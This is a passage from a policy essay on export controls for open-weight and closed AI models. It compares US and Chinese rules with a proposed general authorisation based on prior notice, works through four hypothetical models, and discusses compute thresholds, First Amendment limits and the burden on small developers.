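The developer should usually classify its own model, because it has the training records and no regulator could examine every release. It can misclassify the model, by mistake or on purpose, so officials need the power to ask for those records and run their own tests. A developer that is unsure should be able to get a ruling by a fixed date.

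The threshold also needs scheduled review. Every three months, an authority could announce the best published result on each dangerous ability, and exporters could rely on that figure until the next announcement. The figure would often be slightly out of date, but developers would know which limit applied. The control could lapse after a year unless the government renewed it with fresh evidence. Conditions on a particular model should end once its weights are lawfully public, because restricting its export no longer protects anything.

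### Proposals so far

China's Commerce Ministry has come closest to proposing a general authorisation for open-weight models. Its automatic licence would let an open release proceed "upon registration", according to Global Times. The ministry has not yet said on what grounds it could refuse a licence. As ChinaTalk points out, the registration it has required since October also gives Beijing data on exports. An outright exclusion would not have produced this data.

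The United States, by contrast, set up a voluntary review of new frontier models in 2026, and Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that open-weight models from American companies are exempt. The White House had no plans to publish the framework for the review. Because of the exemption, an American company may choose to show the government its strongest weights before publishing them, but it isn't expected to, even informally.

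Legal scholars and lawyers have written more about the limits of AI export controls than about authorisations. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. The last chokepoint for the weights themselves is their first upload. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections either way.

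In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the US Supreme Court held that a censor must decide within a short, fixed period and must itself go to court to stop a film, and that the court must rule promptly. The Ninth Circuit panel in Bernstein's encryption case faulted the export rules for lacking such safeguards, but the full court later withdrew the panel's opinion. A notice system that lets the developer publish when the review period ends is much closer to the *Freedman* standard than an ordinary export licence is.

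### Four models under three regimes

A general authorisation could work as follows. The government would control the first release or private export of any model trained with at least 10^25 operations, and of any smaller model with a listed dangerous ability. The developer would send the regulator a notice with the model's training compute and test results, and could go ahead after 30 days unless the regulator objected in writing. Private recipients would have to guard the weights if the model beat the best published model at any listed ability. Weights that were already public would be excluded from the controls.

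The table below shows how four hypothetical models would be treated. In the second column the developer is American, and in the third it is Chinese and Beijing has adopted its draft unchanged.

| Model | US rule of January 2025 | China's draft | Authorisation with prior notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finch: open, 8 billion weights, 7 × 10^23 operations | Excluded | Not restricted, unless trained on important data or ranked in the top 10 | No notice |
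| Albatross: open, 2.8 trillion weights, 2 × 10^25 operations | Excluded | Automatic licence for first release, then outside the control | 30 days' notice before first release, then excluded |
| Kestrel: closed, 1.5 × 10^26 operations, weaker than the best open model | Probably a licence, or License Exception AIA | Ordinary licence to deliver the weights | 30 days' notice; no security conditions if weaker at every listed ability |
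| Plover: unpublished biology model, 3 × 10^22 operations | No licence | Probably not restricted, unless trained on important data | 30 days' notice and secure storage if it has a listed ability |

Finch is an easy case. Millions of small models like it are already online, and every regime would leave nearly all of them uncontrolled. The only real complication is the Chinese exception for important data, which does not depend on how capable Finch is.

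Whether Albatross is restricted depends on the measure used. Its training compute is a fifth of the American threshold, so in 2025 its developer could have sent even a private copy to most customers without a licence. The Chinese draft restricts it because of its size alone. The hypothetical authorisation would make an American developer wait 30 days, when it currently doesn't have to wait at all. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the test results.

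The American rule compared training operations instead of abilities, so it would probably not have exempted Kestrel. Kestrel took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train and would have been exempt only if matching the best open model took more than that. If developers could match the open model with 10^25 operations using published methods, Kestrel would be far over the limit. China's draft has no exemption for closed models that are less capable than an open one. The general authorisation would compare the two models' abilities directly and let Kestrel's developer deliver it to a foreign bank after a month, without requiring the bank to install heavy security.

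The order reverses for Plover, and the authorisation is the strictest of the three. Suppose a university spin-off trained Plover to redesign proteins on the surface of human viruses and wants to send it to a laboratory abroad. Its training compute is about 0.03 percent of the American threshold. BIS could have stopped the export only by writing to the company or by finding another list entry that applied to it. In China, Plover would be far below the thresholds for large models, though it might be covered under rankings of specialised abilities. The Straits Times reports that the draft also covers five biomedical technologies, and one of those entries might apply instead.

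The last column looks sensible partly because its conditions were written with these models in mind. A real authorisation would depend on tests for biological abilities, and those tests are much less developed than the tests for hacking. Plover's makers might not know that their model had a listed ability.

### The burden on small developers

Requiring developers to send notice of every model would overwhelm the system with paperwork. Hugging Face alone hosts more than two million models, many of them small variations that one person made in an afternoon. A threshold of 10^25 operations would exempt almost all of these, since only a few dozen models had reached it by Epoch AI's mid-2025 count. Developers above the threshold have the resources to file notices.

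The test for dangerous abilities is harder on small developers because it has no minimum size. A five-person biology company would have to decide whether the test applies to its model and might pay a consultant to find out. Officials could make this easier by defining the covered models by their training data, such as the genomes of viruses that infect humans. Evo 2's developers left those genomes out, so they would need to do nothing. This definition would miss a model that acquired the ability in some other way, but a small company could tell from reading it whether its model was covered. A government laboratory could also run the tests for free.

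Developers who fine-tune someone else's model need a separate rule. If the model is already public, they should not have to submit another notice just because its original training exceeded 10^25 operations. They would have to submit one only if they added a lot of training or trained the model for a listed ability.

### Projects without an exporter

When a loose group of volunteers builds a model, it may be unclear who should send the notice. More than a thousand researchers from dozens of countries worked on BLOOM, an open-weight language model released in 2022. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect coordinated the training of INTELLECT-1 on computers that many contributors supplied across three continents.

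Both projects had an organiser, though, and both were small. Hugging Face coordinated BLOOM, which was trained on a French public supercomputer. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion weights and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the 10^25 threshold. A run large enough to require notice would use thousands of chips for weeks, and somebody has to pay for them. The rule could put the duty on whoever controls the first public upload, or on the organiser of the training if that person is anonymous.

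This objection is much stronger for small modifications. Someone using a false name could fine-tune a public model to be better at hacking and upload it from an unknown country without sending notice. Hosting sites could ask uploaders whether a model has a listed ability, but they would mostly have to believe the answer, and the uploader could use another site. Neither an authorisation nor a licence requirement would stop this person, and an exclusion would not restrict the upload at all.

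### When notice becomes a licence

BIS's 25-day notice system for weaker chips going to China, License Exception NAC, has already drifted towards licensing. By January 2025 BIS had a list of factors for several agencies to review in each case, including the buyer's military ties, whether the chips would join a cluster, and the size of the data centre. BIS hoped its new procedure would lead to more notifications "being approved during the initial review period", but a notification that officials have to approve is in effect a licence application.

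BIS could be expected to scrutinise these chip exports closely, because they were going to China and other arms-embargoed countries. An open release reaches those countries too, so officials reading a notice about a strong model would feel the same pressure to keep asking questions. China's automatic licence could also slow down if the ministry started asking for more documents before accepting a filing as complete.

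A few rules would make this drift harder. The review period should start when the developer submits a short, fixed set of information, and a request for more should not pause it. The regulator could object only because of a listed capability and would have to give its evidence. It could publish how many notices it received, how many it objected to and how long each took, so outsiders would notice if objections became routine.

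An overworked agency might still object on day 29 to gain time. The *Freedman* safeguards would discourage this, because the agency would have to go to court to defend each objection. They would also make it more likely that a dangerous model is published, since a judge might lack the time or expertise to assess a new hacking test and the developer could publish if the agency lost. That risk is acceptable for most models. If a model could help somebody make a human pathogen, a government would probably leave it out of the general authorisation and require an individual licence.
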